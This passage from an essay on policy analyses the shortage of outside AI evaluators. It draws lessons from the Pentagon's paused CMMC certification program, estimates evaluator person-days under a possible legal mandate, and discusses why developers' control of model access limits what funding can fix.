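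CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* argues, however, that officials acted chiefly because of the cost to small businesses, so the shortage was probably not the main reason. The Pentagon estimated that a first assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, of which only $31,000 would go to the assessors. Fixing weak security could cost far more.

This makes the program a weaker warning for AI than it first appears. A leading AI developer could easily afford a $102,000 bill, and there are only a few such developers. On the other hand, defence assessors check a fixed list of requirements, while AI evaluators often have to invent the test. An assessor who knows the list can move between contractors much more easily than a virologist can switch to testing a model's hacking ability.

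Demand for certification continued after the pause. In a summer survey by the assessment firm Redspin, 78% of the contractors surveyed were still working towards certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin has an interest in that result, but large contractors do often require certificates from their suppliers. Banks and hospitals could put similar pressure on AI developers without waiting for a law.

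### Would money solve the shortage?

Donors, governments and companies are putting large sums into evaluation, including the billions that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest. The hopeful view is that evaluators are mainly short of staff, better pay would attract more people, the other inputs can be bought, and developers would give the larger workforce access to their models.

Evaluators do lack people in some fields, but tripling its staff did not get SecureBio more time with Astra.

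Better pay can expand the supply of experienced people over a year or two, but within a few weeks it mostly moves them from one evaluator to another. Hiring from AI developers adds people sooner but creates conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest using recent employees of developers as subcontractors with a narrow technical job, not as lead auditors. They also warn that auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a lawsuit could cost them far more than their fee. Higher pay for staff would not change that, but legal protection for auditors who work in good faith might.

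A donor could pay for most of the other inputs, including computing, secure offices and 20 unpublished software flaws, and new money would probably help soonest there. In the earlier table, though, buying more computing, tests and workplaces would have no effect until the organization had more reviewers.

The last assumption is the weakest. If access supports six evaluations a month and money expands everything else enough for 20, evaluators will still finish only six. Donors can't buy that access. Money would therefore relieve much of the shortage over several years, but it would do little for an evaluator that gets a model on Monday and has to report on Thursday.

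### Bargaining power and legal mandates

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks short windows, limited access and even expensive benchmarks are "downstream of this problem". Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants legal mandates for outside evaluations, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

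Evaluators can't insist on 20 days, because a developer that dislikes their terms can usually release its model without them. A shortage normally strengthens sellers, and only a few dozen organizations have the skills that the richest companies in the world say they want, but this scarcity gives evaluators leverage only if developers have to use them.

Chan's explanation fits the short windows and shared connections well, since developers control both, but it fits the cost of tests less well. Unpublished flaws are expensive because governments and criminals want them. A law on AI evaluation could make developers pay that price, but it would not lower it or give anyone five years of experience.

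Unlike funding, a mandate could still guarantee evaluators a minimum period of adequate access and make demand predictable enough for them to hire before a surge.

The usual objection to a mandate is that it would create demand long before the supply existed. Experience in the three professions supports this. American regulators postponed the audit rules for small companies, the EU extended its deadlines, and the Pentagon suspended its program. Brundage and colleagues warn that "asking the impossible" encourages auditors to cut corners.

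The numbers for AI are much smaller, however. Suppose a law covers six developers, each with four major releases a year, and requires three evaluations of 60 person-days per release. That comes to 4,320 person-days a year, or 18 full-time evaluators. If all six developers each released a model in the same month, the evaluations would take 54 people 20 working days, or 27 people if the law allowed 40 days. The field could probably supply 54 evaluators, but it would be harder to find enough in each specialty and senior people to check their work.

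A mandate therefore seems easier to justify for a few leading developers than for the whole industry. It would have to start with those developers, give evaluators perhaps a year's notice, and set a minimum evaluation window that developers could not shorten. Exceptions for a lack of evaluators would need strict conditions, or they would become too easy to use, like the Pentagon's waivers.

Governments could begin with their own purchases. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits of AI systems that governments buy for uses such as health and defence. This requirement would give developers a commercial reason to provide access while the number of auditors grows, but it would not apply to developers that don't sell to governments.

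They also want funders to pay for public reports, at least quarterly, on audit capacity and how fast it is growing. Legislators could use these figures to decide when to extend a mandate to more developers. The reports should count senior reviewers separately, because a total doesn't show how many people can lead an assessment. Fewer than half of the 633 defence assessors could.
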